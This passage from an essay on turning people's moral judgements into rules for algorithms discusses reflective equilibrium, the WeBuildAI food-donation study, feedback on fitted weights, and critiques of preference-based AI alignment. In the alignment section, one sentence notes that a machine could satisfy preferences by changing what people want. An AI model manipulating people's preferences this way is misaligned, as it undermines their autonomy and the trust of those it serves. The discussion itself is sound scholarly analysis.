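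The main objection is that consistent views can still be wrong. In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, co-author of "Telling More Than We Can Know", made this point about reasoning in general. Many people think that heads is more likely after a run of tails, and some would accept this as a principle. Their judgements and their principle agree, but both are false. Similarly, a person who unintentionally favours younger patients might explain the pattern by saying that everyone deserves a fair share of life. The principle fits the choices, so there is no conflict for the procedure to resolve. The order of cases can also affect people's verdicts, so two people with the same initial views might reach different equilibria.

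Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that it starts only from considered judgements, and that its wide form adds independent information. A gambler, for example, can check a belief about runs of tails by learning probability theory or counting what follows each run. But nobody can count anything to find out how much waiting makes up for a year of life. Reflective equilibrium is therefore a good way to expose conflicts in a person's views, but weak evidence that the views that remain are correct.

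### People who made both kinds of rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had people write a rule, train a model on their choices, and decide which represented them better. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh food charity whose dispatchers often sent donations wherever was convenient. 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how to weigh the recipients' need against the distance volunteers would drive.

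The participants were staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organisations. In the first session, each person saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each pair. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and several other factors. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices. In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to each factor, tried it on three to five pairs, and adjusted it. Thirteen people then made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain their fitted models.

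Before the third session, participants judged 50 new pairs. The researchers then showed them graphs of both models without revealing which was which, and went through every pair where the models disagreed with each other or with the person. Of the 15 people who completed the process, 10 picked the model fitted to their choices and 5 picked the rule they had written.

*WeBuildAI* also reports why people chose as they did. Many who picked the fitted model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it balanced the factors more subtly, or preferred its smooth lines to the abrupt steps in their own rules. Four of the five who picked their written rule said it weighted the important factors properly and screened out the rest. Fitted models sometimes included patterns that people disagreed with, such as giving more points to larger organisations.

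The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, distrusted his own answers to individual cases and thought policy should come from principles. He kept his written rule even though it matched only 76% of his new choices, while the fitted model matched 90%.

One of the charity's staff had almost the opposite experience. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but the pairs reminded her of daily operations, and she chose largely by travel time. She liked the written rule as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but picked the fitted model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

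The ten-to-five result does not show that choices deserve more authority than words. Among the 14 people with complete data, the fitted models matched 83% of new choices on average and the written rules matched 78%, but this test uses choices as the standard. Most people had also retrained their fitted model after writing a rule. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing his rule, he decided that size should not matter, and he made his new choices with that in mind, so his fitted model also reflected his stated principle.

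Lee and colleagues intended this mixture and name reflective equilibrium as one of their aims. But because of it, the study can't separate the appeal of fitted models from the appeal of whatever people made last. A larger study could separate the two by randomly assigning people to write their rule before or after their final set of choices.

The final program had everyone's chosen models vote on each donation. In tests on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency.

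### Showing people their own weights

The graphs in the food study were a form of cognitive feedback, which means showing people the weights in their own judgements, the weights that best predict the outcome, or how well the two match. In 1989 William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed the experiments and concluded that people became more accurate mainly by learning how the attributes related to the outcome, and that learning their own weights added little. So there is no good reason to expect people's judgements to improve just from seeing a graph of their fitted rule.

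When forecasts can be checked against an outcome, a change that makes them more accurate is a correction. For a moral trade-off, a builder has to look at why the person changed. If someone said beforehand that an organisation's size should not count, and stops counting it after learning that they had been, they are correcting their choices by a standard they already held. If the graph gave them the idea that size should not count, they have formed a new preference. The volunteer who had favoured both small and large organisations fits the second description better, since he seems to have had no settled view of size beforehand.

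A member of the charity's staff had a reason that is easier to check. She had assumed that volunteers cared a great deal about travel time, but their models showed that many did not, and she began to question how much weight she gave it herself. This looks like a correction, because she had based that weight partly on a false belief about the volunteers.

An experiment could test how much of the change comes from recognising one's own rule. One group would see their own fitted weights, another would see a stranger's weights labelled as their own, and a third would see nothing. All three would then make more choices. Research on choice blindness suggests that some people would accept the stranger's weights. If the second group's choices also moved towards those weights as much as the first group's moved towards their own, the change would come from persuasion rather than recognition. The third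 group is necessary because people in the kidney studies simplified their rules without any feedback.

### Correcting a machine after seeing its verdicts

Recent software lets people revise a machine's rule when they dislike its answers. In *Editable XAI* (2026), participants wrote rules for predicting house prices and could revise them after seeing real examples. They had access to more accurate guideline rules, but most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. Many repeatedly adjusted a cut-off to see if accuracy improved, and some got tired of this and made drastic changes. House prices have a right answer, so people's attachment to their own rules made those rules worse. In a moral case, a builder would see the same attachment but have no accuracy score to show whether it was a mistake.

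Participants in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) marked a language model's verdicts as wrong and rewrote the guidelines it was applying. The software suggested reasons a verdict might be wrong, which participants found helpful because their own reasons were hard to put into words. A suggestion may help a person express a reason they already had, but it may also supply a plausible one that played no part in their reaction. The software could test this by applying the suggested reason to new cases and asking whether the person agreed with the results.

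*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a reward model for one person from both their explanations and their choices. The person first discusses a varied set of examples, then others for which the model's predictions are uncertain. The model receives the whole conversation and the examples the person has explained. One of the paper's two studies tests the approach on moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car.

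A machine's verdict can also change the human judgement meant to correct it. In the experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and it influenced their judgement whether or not it came with an argument. People do not always defer, though. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), some participants who disagreed with an AI model tried to be more rational, while others assumed the model was wrong because it needed more training. A builder should therefore record a person's own verdict before showing them the machine's.

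### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether builders should aim to satisfy people's preferences, even carefully considered ones. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in an unfamiliar case.

They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not think the two are equally good. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it always produces a winner or a tie.

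Preferences also change, sometimes through learning and sometimes through addiction or oppression, and the preferences alone do not show which version a machine should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes even methods designed to represent diverse views for treating preferences as homogeneous and static.

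Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should follow norms that suit their roles, such as the norms of a good assistant, and that the people affected would agree on. They point out that developers already do something like this. A rater who marks one response as more helpful is usually applying a standard of helpfulness, not stating a personal preference.

A defender of preferences could reply that a machine should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't help when someone's informed preferences change even though they made no mistake. They also accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value for another. Kidney allocation is narrow too, but it involves the kind of sharp moral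 dilemma they exclude.

Another reply is that a hospital still has to allocate a kidney even if life and waiting have no common scale. It needs a trade-off rate, a strict order of priority, a lottery or someone to decide. If it asks people which norm should apply, it again depends on how well they can state their principles, and if it asks them to judge cases, it still has to interpret their choices. Asking what a hospital ought to do may still help people leave out influences they reject, though many of the kidney interviewees were already partly answering that question.

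*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a compromise: a machine must respect a fixed minimum of principles but can accommodate different values beyond it. The paper accepts that this minimum would rule out many preferences that people actually have. For instance, a kidney program could be forbidden to consider race, whatever people's choices implied. But the minimum would not settle the choice between A and B, because a rule that favours longer life and one that favours longer waiting could both meet it.
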